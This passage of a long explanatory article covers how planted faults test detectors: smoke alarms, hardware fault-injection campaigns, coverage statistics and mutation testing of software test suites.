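# Testing detectors with planted faults: fault injection, mutation testing and chaos engineering

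## What a planted fault can show about a detector

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault in a system, or imitating the effect of one, to observe the response. Engineers use it, among other things, to check detectors. A detector is anything meant to signal that something is wrong, such as an error-checking circuit in a processor, a suite of software tests, a rule that pages an engineer when a website slows down, or a program that reads an AI agent's records and flags misconduct. Three engineering traditions use planted faults: fault injection in fault-tolerant computing, mutation testing in software development, and chaos engineering in large online services.

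Fault injection, mutation testing and chaos engineering all deal with the same difficulty. A detector usually reports nothing, which can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the detector isn't working.

The household smoke alarm is the familiar case. On a night without a fire, a working alarm and a broken one behave identically, so a thousand quiet nights give a family no clue as to which kind it owns. The alarm itself is little help. Lee, in *Smoke Alarm Paradox*, a staff paper from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), points out that home alarms typically have no self-test and no way of informing anyone that they have stopped working. Householders have to guess, and a fair number guess wrong. For CPSC's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), field teams went door to door and tested 1,314 alarms in 985 American homes. They found that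 79% worked at once, 13% worked after someone dealt with the battery, and 9% stayed dead whatever the team did. Among households that believed all their alarms worked, 16% had at least one that did not. Some people erred in the other direction: of the households that doubted their alarms, 40% turned out to have no problem at all. (Only about 7% of the contact attempts led to an interview, so these percentages are rougher than they look.)

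A tester can tell a dead alarm from a working one by supplying a known fault, or something close enough to a fault that the alarm should respond. What the test shows depends on what the tester supplies. According to *How can I tell if my smoke alarm is working?*, a page by the manufacturer Kidde, holding down the test button sounds the alarm if the circuitry, horn and battery work. The Red Cross goes a little further and describes the button as a test of all electronic functions. In both descriptions the test involves no smoke, so a loud noise is good evidence that the horn works but doesn't show whether smoke from a burning sofa would get into the device and set it off.

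Professionals therefore use more than one test. Hammerberg (2022), in *Tried and Tested*, distinguishes three: a functional test of the circuits, a smoke entry test of whether the detector goes into alarm when it should, and a sensitivity test of whether it responds within its rated range. He considers the sensitivity test the most important. It is also the most exacting, because the tester has to know how much smoke the detector receives. The American fire alarm code, as excerpted in QRFS's *Testing Smoke Detectors with Smoke in a Can*, forbids measuring sensitivity with an unmeasured puff of aerosol, which can show only that the sensor responds to some amount of smoke.

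A passed test also goes out of date. Lee reports a calculation for an alarm with ten years of service, a failure rate of four per million hours, and an owner who replaces it within two weeks of finding it dead. With one test a year, the home goes unprotected for an estimated 33.5 weeks of the ten years. Monthly tests cut that to 5 weeks and weekly tests to 3. (The figures seem to describe alarms that do break down at some point. At this failure rate about seven in ten would last the full ten years.)

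### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build computers to keep working when parts of them break distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. Arlat, in *Dependable Computing and Assessment of Dependability*, arranges them in a chain. A fault is the cause, such as a broken wire or a bug. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when a user gets something other than what the system should deliver.

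If one memory cell in a bank's computer sticks permanently at 1, that is a fault. It may have no effect for a while, because no program is using the cell. When a program stores a customer's balance there and the balance is wrong, that is an error. If the bank then sends out a statement with the wrong balance, that is a failure. A fault may never cause an error, because nothing ever uses the cell, and an error may never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad balance before anyone reads it. Arlat notes that many errors never reach the outside of the system. Software testers use the words in much the same way. In *Mutation 2000*, Offutt and Untch use "fault" for the group of incorrect statements in a program and "failure" for the incorrect output or crash that results.

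Arlat turns the chain into a rough formula:

Dependability ≈ 1 − Pr(fault) × Pr(error | fault) × Pr(failure | error)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the probability that a failure follows once an error exists. Adding protective machinery to a computer adds parts, and more parts means more faults. Some protective routines, such as those that sweep through memory, also expose errors that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The first two probabilities therefore go up, and protection can reduce the chance of failure only by making the third much smaller. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

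Detectors rarely observe a fault directly. They respond to the errors or failures it causes, so experimenters can test a detector by producing an error without the fault behind it. Early injection studies either simulated faults or put them physically into the hardware, which is awkward to do. Arlat describes a shift towards software that alters bits in the memory or registers of a running machine to put it in the state a hardware fault would have produced. Strictly speaking this is error injection, though most people still call it fault injection. Smoke alarms can be tested in a similar way. In CPSC's earlier survey, from 1992, the teams used a standard aerosol smoke instead of a fire and, as Neily, Smith and Shapiro explain, collected the detectors that did not respond for laboratory examination.

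Arlat lists four ingredients of an injection experiment: the set of faults, the system's activity while they are present, the readouts collected, and the measures calculated from those readouts. People often overlook the activity. A fault in an idle part of the machine produces no error, so a detector that doesn't report it hasn't missed anything it could have detected.

### Four outcomes, of which planting shows two

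On any occasion, a detector produces one of four outcomes. When a fault is present, the outcome is a hit if the detector fires and a miss if it doesn't. When no fault is present, the outcome is a false alarm if the detector fires and a correct silence if it doesn't.

When a detector stays silent in ordinary operation, an observer can't tell whether it missed a fault or there was none to catch. If an experimenter has planted a fault that the detector should catch, silence is a miss. The share of such trials in which the detector fires estimates its detection coverage, the probability that it fires when there is a fault it should catch.

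The method works because every trial contains a fault, but this also means that no trial can end in a false alarm or a correct silence. A smoke alarm that was stuck on would pass every test with a can of aerosol, and its coverage would be 100%. To find the false alarm rate, somebody has to watch the detector while nothing is wrong. In CPSC's survey, the field teams could discover dead alarms by testing them, but to learn about false alarms the interviewers had to ask whether any alarm had gone off in the past twelve months when there was no fire.

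Good coverage of planted faults also doesn't indicate whether a detector will raise false alarms. The usual advice is to keep smoke alarms at least ten feet from the stove so that cooking does not set them off. CPSC's teams found that 53% of the alarms closest to a kitchen were nearer than that. Many of these alarms presumably detect smoke very well, including smoke from cooking.

### Noticing a fault and surviving it

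Planted faults can test two things that are easily confused: whether the system detects the fault, and whether it tolerates the fault, meaning that users still get correct service. In most designs, detection comes first and triggers recovery, but a system can detect a fault without tolerating it, or tolerate one it never detects.

A computer with triple modular redundancy does every calculation on three identical units and takes the majority answer. If one unit starts producing wrong answers, the other two outvote it and the output stays correct. The vote takes place whether or not anything is wrong, so the machine can survive the fault without anybody learning of it. It then has only two good units and may not survive a second failure. Arlat points out this weakness in designs that add duplicate channels without good means of finding and isolating failed ones.

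A detector can also work correctly while the system it monitors still fails, just as a smoke alarm can go off promptly and the house can still burn down. In computing, Arlat describes "self-checking" components, which either deliver correct service or explicitly raise an error signal. The signal is valuable, but it doesn't replace the service, and something else has to act on it.

It is not always clear what a published coverage figure measures. Reliability models originally defined coverage as the probability that a system recovers, given that something has gone wrong in it. Arlat adds that what counts as recovery depends on the system, and in some cases may mean only detection. Suppose an experimenter runs a machine 100 times, planting one fault each time, and the machine keeps delivering correct service in 90 runs and raises an alarm in 60. Both 90% and 60% describe the experiment accurately,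 but someone who wants to know whether the alarm can be trusted needs the 60% figure and would be badly misled by the 90% figure.

### Three traditions

The oldest of the three traditions is fault-tolerant computing. Arlat traces the notion of coverage to the late 1960s, when it let people modelling computer reliability account for the possibility that the protective mechanisms might themselves fall short. Campaigns to inject faults into real hardware followed from around 1980. Mutation testing began with "Fault Diagnosis of Computer Programs", a term paper Richard Lipton wrote for a class in 1971. Major publications did not appear until the end of that decade, and Offutt and Untch say the paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward is generally cited as the seminal one. The method is to make many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate change, and count how many the tests can tell from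 the original.

Chaos engineering began in companies rather than universities. Amazon rehearsed outages in exercises called game days, and Netflix wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random. In *Chaos Engineering*, a review of 96 academic and industry sources, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024) credit Netflix with pioneering the approach in 2008 and date its first formal statement to 2016. They say it differs from conventional testing mainly in where it takes place. Conventional tests check a system before release, in a controlled setting, whereas chaos engineers introduce faults into the live service or something very like it. Chaos engineers usually want to know mainly whether the service survives. Mutation testers check only whether the tests detect the fault, since nobody expects a program to recover from a mutation.

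### From planted faults to real ones

A test with planted faults shows how a detector performs on those faults, for example that it fired on 47 out of 50. To learn about faults that nobody planted, the experimenter has to infer that a detector that fires on planted faults will also fire on real ones. Offutt and Untch give mutation testing's version of this inference as the method's fundamental premise, in a formulation they credit to Geist: if a program contains a real fault, there will usually be some mutants that a test can expose only if it also exposes that fault.

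For detectors in general, the inference rests on six premises.

1. Enough faults were planted. One success with one puff of smoke is compatible with a sensor that works half the time.

2. Simple faults stand in for complex ones. Experimenters tend to flip a single bit or change a single line of code, while a real breakdown may involve several things going wrong together. In mutation testing the corresponding hypothesis is the coupling effect: tests that catch all the simple faults in a program will also catch most of the complex ones.

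3. The faults counted are ones that the detector ought to catch. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, and Offutt and Untch leave these out of the score because no test could expose them. CPSC's questionnaire makes a similar allowance. Where a household had had a fire and its smoke alarms had stayed silent, the interviewer asked whether enough smoke had reached the alarm that it should have sounded.

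4. Planted faults resemble real ones, in kind, in frequency and in how hard they are to detect. Aerosol from a can has to be a fair stand-in for a smouldering mattress.

5. The test covered the whole path, under real conditions. For a smoke alarm the path begins with smoke drifting down a hallway and ends with somebody getting out of bed. The test button joins it partway along.

6. Nothing behaved differently because it was a test. People who know that a drill is due at ten o'clock are likely to be awake, dressed and standing near the door.

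## Detection coverage: how often a detector fires when a fault is present

Written as a conditional probability, detection coverage is

C = Pr(detector fires | a fault that it should catch is present)

A detector with a coverage of 0.99 misses one in a hundred of the faults it should catch. Coverage does not measure how often those faults occur, so it can be 0.99 both for a machine that breaks down daily and for one that breaks down once in a century.

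A spare computer helps only if the system detects that the main one has failed, identifies the faulty part, isolates it and switches to the spare. If any of these steps goes wrong, the fault can spread and bring down the whole system even though the spare works. Early work behind the idea of coverage includes a 1969 paper by Bouricius, Carter and Schneider on the reliability of self-repairing computers. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, cite it among the studies that showed how strongly protective mechanisms affect a system's dependability. The book chapter *Imperfect Fault Coverage* also dates wide recognition of this problem to 1969.

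Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, accordingly use "coverage" in the broader sense of recovery. In a design where recovery starts only after detection, the two meanings are related by a product:

Pr(recovery | fault) = Pr(detection | fault) × Pr(recovery | detection)

The share of faults a system recovers from can't exceed its detection coverage. If the detectors catch 95% of faults and the switch to the spare works 98% of the time, the system recovers from about 93%.

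### A duplicated computer

Suppose two identical computers share a job that either could do alone. Each breaks down during a mission with probability p = 0.001, independently of the other. If one breaks down and the detector catches the fault, the other takes over. If the detector misses it, the broken computer keeps producing wrong results, and the pair has failed even though the other computer still works.

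The pair can fail in two ways. Both machines may break down, which has probability p². Or exactly one may break down, with probability 2p(1 − p), and the detector may miss it, with probability 1 − C. Adding these gives

Pr(loss) = p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − C)

At a coverage of 0.99, this is 0.000001 + 0.001998 × 0.01, or about 2.1 in 100,000. At 0.9999, it is 0.000001 + 0.001998 × 0.0001, or about 1.2 in a million. Raising coverage by less than one percentage point makes the loss roughly seventeen times less likely.

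At a coverage of 0.99, about 95% of losses come from a single undetected breakdown, and only 5% from both computers breaking down. Raising coverage to 0.9999 on the old machines would reduce losses more than keeping the old detector and replacing both machines with ones ten times as reliable, which would still leave the chance of loss at about 2 in a million. With no detector, the pair would fail about twice as often as a single computer, because a breakdown in either machine can spoil the result. Under these assumptions, the second computer reduces the chance of loss only when coverage exceeds 50%.

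### Running an injection campaign

Engineers began to measure coverage because they could not tell 0.99 from 0.9999 by looking at a circuit diagram. One early subject was FTMP, a fault-tolerant multiprocessor developed for NASA as an aircraft flight computer. In 1983 J. H. Lala reported experiments on its fault detection, isolation and reconfiguration. Karlsson, Folkesson and colleagues, in *Integration and Comparison of Three Physical Fault Injection Techniques*, list the FTMP test facility among the tools for pin-level injection, in which the experimenter forces a false electrical signal onto the pins of a chip.

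A group in Toulouse turned such experiments into a general method. In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) proposed injecting physical faults into a working prototype with both its hardware and its software. The 1993 study extended the method and linked its results to predictions of how long a system will run before it fails. It applied the four-part scheme of faults, activations (the system's activity), readouts and measures to Delta-4, a European design for computer networks that keep working when one of their computers breaks.

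The Delta-4 prototype had four computers on a local network, each made up of a host machine and a network controller. Self-checking hardware in the controller was supposed to withdraw the computer from the network if the controller developed a fault. The other three computers then had to keep exchanging messages correctly. The researchers wanted to know how often both steps worked.

The researchers used a tool called MESSALINE to force a constant 0 or 1 onto up to three pins at a time, on 86 chips of one computer's controller board. They chose mostly intermittent faults, which they considered the most likely kind in practice, but included some transient and some permanent ones.

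The activations were two types of network traffic in various patterns, so that faults would arrive while the controller was doing different things. Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both the faults and the activations at random from those expected in real operation, because a convenient selection biases the estimate. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) reports that in experiments with another tool, Ferrari, many faults in input-output routines and system libraries went undetected because the test programs, which served as the activations, seldom used those routines.

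For each run, the team recorded whether the fault caused an error, whether the faulty computer's hardware detected the error and withdrew the computer from the network, and whether the other three computers continued to communicate properly. Current sensors on the injection devices showed that the fault caused an error in 93% of the runs, and the team left out the rest.

In some runs there was an error and no detector fired, yet the network kept working normally. A mechanism that nobody was observing may have removed the error, or the error may still have been in the machine when the run ended. The researchers suggest that a cautious analyst should count such runs as potential failures.

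The measures are the proportions and times calculated from the readouts. The campaign comprised almost 20,000 runs of about five minutes each, or about ten weeks of continuous machine time. With the original controller and an early version of the communication software, the network tolerated 85.02% of the faults that caused errors. A later software version raised this to 90.32%. With newer software and a new controller that duplicated its circuitry to check itself, the network tolerated 99.55%, failing to tolerate 18 faults out of 4,019. The newer software made no significant difference on the old controller, so the researchers attributed most of the improvement to the self-checking hardware.

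All three percentages measure fault tolerance rather than detection. In the failures, healthy computers dropped off the network along with the faulty one. With the original controller and early software, a fault in one computer caused all three of its neighbours to drop off too in 3.45% of cases.

The team then put these results into a model of the network's lifetime. On their most favourable assumptions, the best version would run about 2,000 times as long as a single computer before its first failure, but uncertainty in the measured coverage gave a range of 800 to 4,000. The range is wide because the lifetime estimate depends on the failures, and there were only 18 in 4,019 trials.

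A campaign can also find flaws in the protective mechanisms themselves, but random sampling is inefficient for this because many of the sampled faults exercise the same part of the mechanism. Avresky, Arlat and colleagues (1996), in *Fault Injection for Formal Testing of Fault Tolerance*, mapped the possible paths through one of Delta-4's protocols and chose faults that would make the software follow them. They found two flaws in a protocol that others had already verified by formal methods. Such a campaign can't estimate coverage, because the faults are chosen for the trouble they might cause, regardless of how often they occur.

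### Detection latency

Detection latency is the time from a fault, or from the first error it causes, to the detector's signal. Arlat and colleagues measure it from the error and call the time between the fault and the error dormancy. This distinction helps explain late alarms. If an alarm comes an hour after a wire breaks, the detector may have been slow, or the machine may not have used the wire for the first 59 minutes.

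Latency complicates the definition of coverage, since a detector that fires in the end may not have fired yet. Leber, Reisinger and colleagues, in *Comparison and Integration of Three Diverse Physical Fault Injection Techniques*, therefore define coverage as a function of time:

C(t) = Pr(T ≤ t)

Here T is the time from the fault until it is correctly handled, or, for a detector, until the detector signals. The curve rises and then levels off, usually below 1 because some faults are never caught. People who quote a single coverage figure generally mean the level where the curve flattens.

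No experiment lasts long enough to be sure of measuring the full share of faults that a detector would eventually catch. Suppose an experimenter plants 100 faults, and the detector would catch 90 of them within a second, five after three minutes, and five never. Measured coverage is 90% if each run lasts one minute and 95% if each lasts five. The one-minute runs also give a mean latency of less than a second, while the mean for all 95 detectable faults is around ten seconds. Stopping early therefore understates both coverage and latency. Leber and colleagues advise running preliminary experiments to choose how long each run should last.

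To measure latency, experimenters must know when the fault began, and how easily they can find out depends on how they planted it. When a fault is injected through a chip's pins, the tool that applies the signal can record the time. Radiation strikes a chip at unpredictable moments, so experimenters run an identical chip in step with the irradiated one and start the clock when their outputs first differ. This works only if the two chips otherwise behave identically down to the clock cycle. For electrical interference, Karlsson and colleagues rate the possibility of measuring latency as low, because the disturbance is hard to confine to one of the two chips.

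A slow detector is dangerous chiefly because something else may break in the meantime. The 1993 study by Arlat and colleagues gives an approximation for this:

effective coverage ≈ C − λ × (mean handling time)

where λ is the rate at which a second, critical fault arrives. If the second computer of a pair breaks down on average once in 10,000 hours, a handling time of ten seconds lowers the effective coverage by about 0.0000003, which nobody need worry about. But if the only detector is a self-test that runs once a week, a fault waits 84 hours on average, and the reduction is 0.0084. That would cancel most of the benefit of going from 0.99 to 0.9999.

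Arlat and colleagues examined this trade-off in a model of a duplicated computer that had been used to evaluate designs for French railway signalling. In the model, stopping the service after detecting an error is a benign failure, and continuing with an undetected error is a catastrophic one. For the usual ratios of handling time to time between breakdowns, the final level of coverage mattered much more than the speed, and they concluded that experimenters should estimate it with particular care.

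### Four ways of planting a fault in the same machine

The Delta-4 results came from faults injected on pins. It is hard to tell from published campaigns whether another method would have given the same results, since most used different techniques on different machines. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues avoided this problem by applying four techniques to one system, MARS, a distributed real-time computer from the Vienna University of Technology (*Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, 2003).

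A computer in MARS is supposed to be "fail-silent". It may send correct messages, no messages, or messages that the receiver can recognise as wrong, but never a plausible wrong message. Several layers of detectors enforce this:

- Hardware detectors include the processor's own traps for illegal instructions and forbidden addresses, and separate circuits on the board that watch for such things as corrupted memory.
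- System-software detectors are checks in the operating system and checks that the compiler inserts, for instance that a variable stays within its range.
- End-to-end checks consist of checksums on messages and of running each task twice and comparing the results.

When any of these detectors fires, the computer saves a record of the error and restarts, so the experimenters could see which detector had caught each error. The test program controlled a ball rolling on a tilting plate, using simulated data instead of the camera. A second computer ran the same program without injected faults, and a third compared their messages.

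Researchers in Gothenburg opened the processor's packaging and exposed the chip to californium-252 in a small vacuum chamber, where heavy ions flipped bits deep inside it. The Toulouse group forced signals onto pins. The Vienna team applied bursts of electromagnetic interference, using either two metal plates with the circuit board between them or a probe held over a single chip. For the fourth technique, the experimenters used software to flip one random bit in the program's instructions or data before loading it.

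The share of errors that reached the end-to-end checks varied enormously with the technique:

| How the researchers planted the fault | Share of errors caught by end-to-end checks |
|---|---|
| Signals forced onto pins | below 0.2% |
| Electromagnetic interference | below 0.5% |
| Heavy ions | below 3.6% |
| Bit flipped in the program's instructions | 12%, or 24.3% with tasks run twice |
| Bit flipped in the program's data | above 95% |

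With the three physical techniques, hardware detectors caught most of the errors. In the pin experiments, they caught over 90% when the faults were in the half of the computer that ran the program, and about 75% when they were in the half that handled communication. Which hardware detectors fired also varied with the technique. When the interference probe sat directly on the processor, the processor's own traps caught nearly all the errors, and almost all of those detections were spurious interrupts. Pins were better at exercising the circuits outside the processor. One such circuit, which stops a computer from transmitting out of turn, detected 11.6% of the errors in the pin experiments, 5.0% with heavy ions and 1.9% with interference. It never fired in the software experiments that the study reports.

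These shares depend on which other detectors are running, so they don't measure each detector's coverage. A detector late in the chain can catch only the errors that earlier ones let through, and when two detectors would both respond to an error, only one gets the credit. Hardware detectors caught over 70% of the reported errors from flipped data bits when the end-to-end checks were off, but under 5% when the checks were on, because the checksums caught the errors first.

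In the physical experiments, the researchers kept injecting faults until the computer failed, so the percentages are shares of failures and can't be converted into a probability of detection per fault. In the software experiments, each run had a time limit, and the comparison excludes the runs in which the planted bit had no visible effect (up to 42%).

The most important measure for MARS is how often a plausible wrong message escaped. With heavy ions aimed at the main processor, this happened in 2.4% of cases without end-to-end checks and in 0.5% with checksums and double execution. The remaining 0.5% puzzled the researchers, because running a task twice should expose any brief disturbance. They suspected that the radiation had sometimes caused a latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that lasts long enough to spoil both runs in the same way. When they added a third run with inputs whose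 correct answer they knew, the wrong messages disappeared, and the extra run caught 0.8% of the errors. This supports the latch-up explanation, but the researchers couldn't observe the chip closely enough to prove it.

In the pin experiments, only three wrong messages escaped detection, compared with 3,266 error reports. A team with only these results could reasonably have judged the end-to-end checks a waste of processing time and removed them, leaving its system exposed to the errors that heavy ions produce. A team that had only flipped bits in data might have cut back on the hardware detectors instead. Double execution removed every escape in the software experiments, but some remained under radiation, so the software results alone would have been misleading about it too.

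Software injection deserves particular caution here because it is what most people use. It needs no special equipment and the experimenter can repeat a fault exactly. Arlat and colleagues call it the preferred approach, and most of the time the only one. Flipping bits in instructions did reproduce the physical techniques fairly well in one respect, with hardware detectors catching over 60% of the resulting errors. But none of the special detection circuits on the MARS board fired in the reported software runs, so a software-only campaign would have left them untested. Hsueh and colleagues add some general limitations: software can't place a fault where software has no access, the injection code may disturb the program it is testing, and its timing is too coarse to follow very brief errors. (The MARS experimenters avoided the disturbance by altering the program before it ran.)

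The physical techniques also have drawbacks. In the MARS experiments, small changes in the interference voltage altered the results substantially, and the researchers left one interference campaign out of their comparison because its results were so different from the rest. Heavy ions give statistically repeatable results, but experimenters can't choose which bit they hit or when. Injecting faults at the pins gives good control, but on a highly integrated chip the pins are far from most of the places where a fault could occur.

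All four techniques need a working machine. Before one is built, engineers can inject faults into a simulation, which is cheap and can be done while the design can still be changed. The result depends on the simplifications in the model and on the assumed pattern of faults, and Hsueh and colleagues regard tests on a prototype as more accurate. Skarin, Barbosa and Karlsson (2010), in *Comparing and Validating Measurements of Dependability Attributes*, warn that results may also differ somewhat between injection techniques for the same fault. They used three techniques that could inject identical faults from a shared database.

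### How many trials

A campaign plants only a sample of faults, so its detection rate will differ somewhat from the true coverage, C. If a detector fires in k of n independent trials, the estimate of C is k/n, and its standard error is approximately the square root of C(1 − C)/n. Textbooks often give the 95% confidence interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works badly when coverage is near 100%, as people hope it will be. For a detector that caught 47 of 50 faults, it gives a range of 87% to 101%. The Wilson interval is better and gives 84% to 98%. With fifty trials, we can therefore show that a detector works fairly well, but we can't tell whether it misses one fault in six or one in fifty.

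For the best version of Delta-4, Arlat and colleagues give limits of 99.34% and 99.70% around their estimate of 99.55%. (The limits seem to be 95% limits taken one at a time. An interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time would be slightly wider, at about 99.29% to 99.72%.)

A perfect score calls for a different calculation. Let m be the true miss rate. The probability that a detector gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this probability 5%:

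(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Because ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small, taking logarithms gives m ≈ 3.0/n. If a detector misses nothing in n trials, its miss rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A detector that catches 50 faults out of 50 could still have a miss rate of 6%. In the 4,019 Delta-4 runs, no fault caused exactly two healthy computers to drop off the network. By the same rule, the upper limit for that event is 0.075%, close to the reported 0.07%.

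The duplicated computer needed a coverage of 0.9999, which allows at most 1 miss in 10,000 faults. Establishing that bound takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, or 104 days of continuous running at five minutes a trial. If one miss occurs, the same bound needs about 47,000 trials.

These formulas also assume that the trials are independent, and planting the same fault 30,000 times would satisfy the arithmetic while testing very little.

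### Weighting by real frequency

The detection rate in a campaign reflects the mixture of faults that the experimenter happened to plant. If real faults come in a different mixture, the experimenter has to weight the coverage of each class by its share of real faults:

C = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …

Suppose a detector catches 90% of memory faults and 99% of processor faults, and that memory accounts for 80% of real faults and the processor for the rest. Its coverage in service is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.99, or 91.8%. An experimenter who planted equal numbers of each and took the overall rate would report 94.5%. In service, the detector would miss 8.2% of faults instead of the expected 5.5%, or about 50% more.

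More trials don't fix this. With 1,000 faults planted in each class, the unweighted figure's confidence interval is about 93.5% to 95.5%, which excludes the correct value. The weighted interval from the same 2,000 trials is about 90.3% to 93.3%.

Karlsson and colleagues accept that engineers could in principle estimate real coverage as a weighted mean over several injection techniques. But engineers rarely know the full set of real faults in detail, and they know even less about how often each occurs, so the calculation is very difficult and often impossible. Karlsson and colleagues recommend treating each technique as a benchmark for comparing detectors. Even without weights, the coverage of the detector above must lie between 90% and 99% if every real fault belongs to one of the two classes.

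That condition is hard to meet. Leber and colleagues distinguish coverage lost because a mechanism handles the expected faults badly from coverage lost because the designers expected the wrong faults, and injection can measure only the first kind of loss. If 5% of real faults belong to a class that nobody thought to plant, a detector with a measured coverage of 0.9999 on all the others could have a true coverage as low as 0.95.

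## Mutation testing: whether a test suite notices small changes to a program

In the experiments on Delta-4 and MARS, the detectors were part of the machine. In software development the main detector is the test suite, a collection of small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and check the results. When every test passes, the software may be correct or the tests may be too weak. Mutation testing helps to tell which by running the tests on mutants, copies of the program that have each been deliberately altered in a small way. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails on it, and survives if they all pass.

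In *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, Jia and Harman trace the field to Lipton's term paper, Hamlet's "Testing Programs with the Aid of a Compiler" (1977), and "Hints on Test Data Selection" (1978) by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. Timothy Budd wrote a doctoral thesis on the method at Yale in 1980. By then researchers had a working tool, PIMS, which made mutants of Fortran programs and ran the user's tests on them.

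### From mutation operators to a score

A mutation operator is a rule for making mutants, such as "replace one arithmetic operator with another" or "delete a statement". A mutation testing tool applies each operator wherever it fits, making a new mutant each time. Mothra, a well-known set of tools from 1987, had 22 mutation operators.

Suppose a company runs a website and wants to page an engineer when too many requests fail. A programmer writes this alert rule:

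fire if errors / requests > 0.05

An alert rule is itself a detector, but here it is the program under test, and the detector being evaluated is the programmer's two tests for the rule. One test checks that the rule stays silent with 1 error in 100 requests, and the other checks that it fires with 60 errors in 100.

Each of four mutants makes one change to the rule. The first replaces "greater than" with "at least", the second replaces 0.05 with 0.5, the third replaces division with multiplication, and the fourth replaces "greater than" with "less than". The table shows what each version does. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's result on that test differs from the original's.

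| Test | Original | "At least" | 0.5 | Multiplication | "Less than" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 error in 100 | silent | silent | silent | fires | fires |
| 60 in 100 | fires | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| 10 in 100 (added later) | fires | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| 5 in 100 (added later) | silent | fires | silent | fires | silent |

Before running any mutants, the tester runs the tests on the original and checks that its answers are right. If one is wrong, the tester has found a bug and fixes it first. The tool then runs the tests on each mutant and calculates the mutation score:

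mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, and none of these four does. The two original tests kill the multiplication and "less than" mutants, so the score is 2/4, or 50%.

The surviving mutants show which tests are missing. The 0.5 mutant gives a different answer from the original program only when the error rate is above 5% and no higher than 50%, and neither test uses such a rate. A test with 10 errors in 100 kills it. The "at least" mutant differs only at exactly 5%, so killing it requires a test at that rate, such as 5 errors in 100. Adding these two tests raises the score to 100%.

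To write the test for 5 in 100, somebody has to decide what the rule should do at exactly 5%. If the company wanted an alert at that point, the original is wrong and the "at least" mutant is right. Mutation testing usually finds bugs this way. Offutt and Untch explain that it measures the quality of the tests, and that testing the program is, strictly speaking, a side effect.

A score of 100% depends on which mutants were planted. If somebody changed the threshold from 0.05 to 0.07, all four tests would still pass, because none of them uses an error rate between those values. Killing this mutant would take a test with 6 errors in 100, which would also kill the mutant that changed the threshold to 0.5. Subtle mutants therefore take better tests to kill than crude ones do. For this reason Offutt and Untch call a set of tests that kills every mutant "adequate relative to the mutants" rather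 than simply "adequate".

Planting every possible change takes too much computation. According to Offutt and Untch, the number of mutants grows with the number of data references in the program times the number of data objects, and each mutant needs at least one run. In trials, five of Mothra's 22 operators gave almost the same results as the full set with between a quarter and a fiftieth of the computation. These five replace arithmetic, relational and logical operators, insert unary operators such as a minus sign, and force expressions to be positive, negative or zero. None of them replaces one constant with another, as the change from 0.05 to 0.5 does.

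### What it takes to kill a mutant

Offutt and Untch give three conditions for a test to kill a mutant: it must reach the changed code, the change must corrupt the program's internal state, and the corruption must spread to the output. Mothra compared the mutant's output with the original's automatically. In an ordinary test suite, a programmer has to write assertions (statements of what the result should be), so the test must also include an assertion that checks the output that went wrong.

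A test of the alert rule can fall short at any of these steps:

1. Reach. If no test ever runs the rule, every mutant survives.
2. Corrupt. With 1 error in 100, the "at least" mutant compares 0.01 with 0.05 and gets "no", exactly as the original does. Nothing has gone wrong that a test could detect.
3. Spread. With 60 errors in 100, the multiplication mutant calculates 6,000 instead of 0.6. That is badly wrong, but both numbers exceed 0.05, so the rule fires either way.
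4. Check. With 1 error in 100, the multiplication mutant calculates 100 and fires when it should be silent. If the test runs the rule and ignores the answer, it passes anyway.

The steps follow the chain from fault to failure. The mutation is the fault, the value of 6,000 is an error, and an unwarranted alert is a failure. Most of the hardware detectors in MARS responded to errors inside the machine. A test usually responds only to failures, so an error has more opportunity to disappear before the test can detect it.

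In the programs that researchers first studied, errors seem to have spread fairly reliably. Godzilla, a companion tool to Mothra, chose test inputs that would reach the mutated code and corrupt the state, but did not directly try to make the corruption spread. Its tests still killed over 90% of the mutants in most programs. Weak mutation compares the mutant's internal state with the original's soon after the changed code has run, without waiting for the final output. Offutt and Untch report that it produced tests almost as effective as those from full runs and cut execution time by at least half. Neither result is evidence about the fourth condition, because both tools did the checking themselves.

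### Code that tests run but do not check

Many teams judge their tests by code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests execute, which is unrelated to detection coverage. Code coverage shows only that the tests reach the code. A single test with 1 error in 100 gives the alert rule 100% code coverage. If the assertion were deleted from that test, code coverage would stay at 100%, but the test would no longer kill any of the four mutants.

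*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from Google. A function creates an empty buffer, copies data into it and returns it. The tests call the function but don't check the buffer's contents, so the line that copies the data counts as covered even though the tests would pass without it.

In 2016, Niedermayr and colleagues looked for extreme cases of this. They deleted the contents of a method (a named block of code that does one job) and ran the tests. They called a method pseudo-tested if the tests executed it but all still passed without its contents. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues repeated the experiment on 21 open-source Java projects in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018). If a method had to return a value, they substituted fixed values such as 0 and 1, or true and false, and counted the method as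 pseudo-tested only if the tests passed with every substitute. They left out trivial methods that developers wouldn't normally test.

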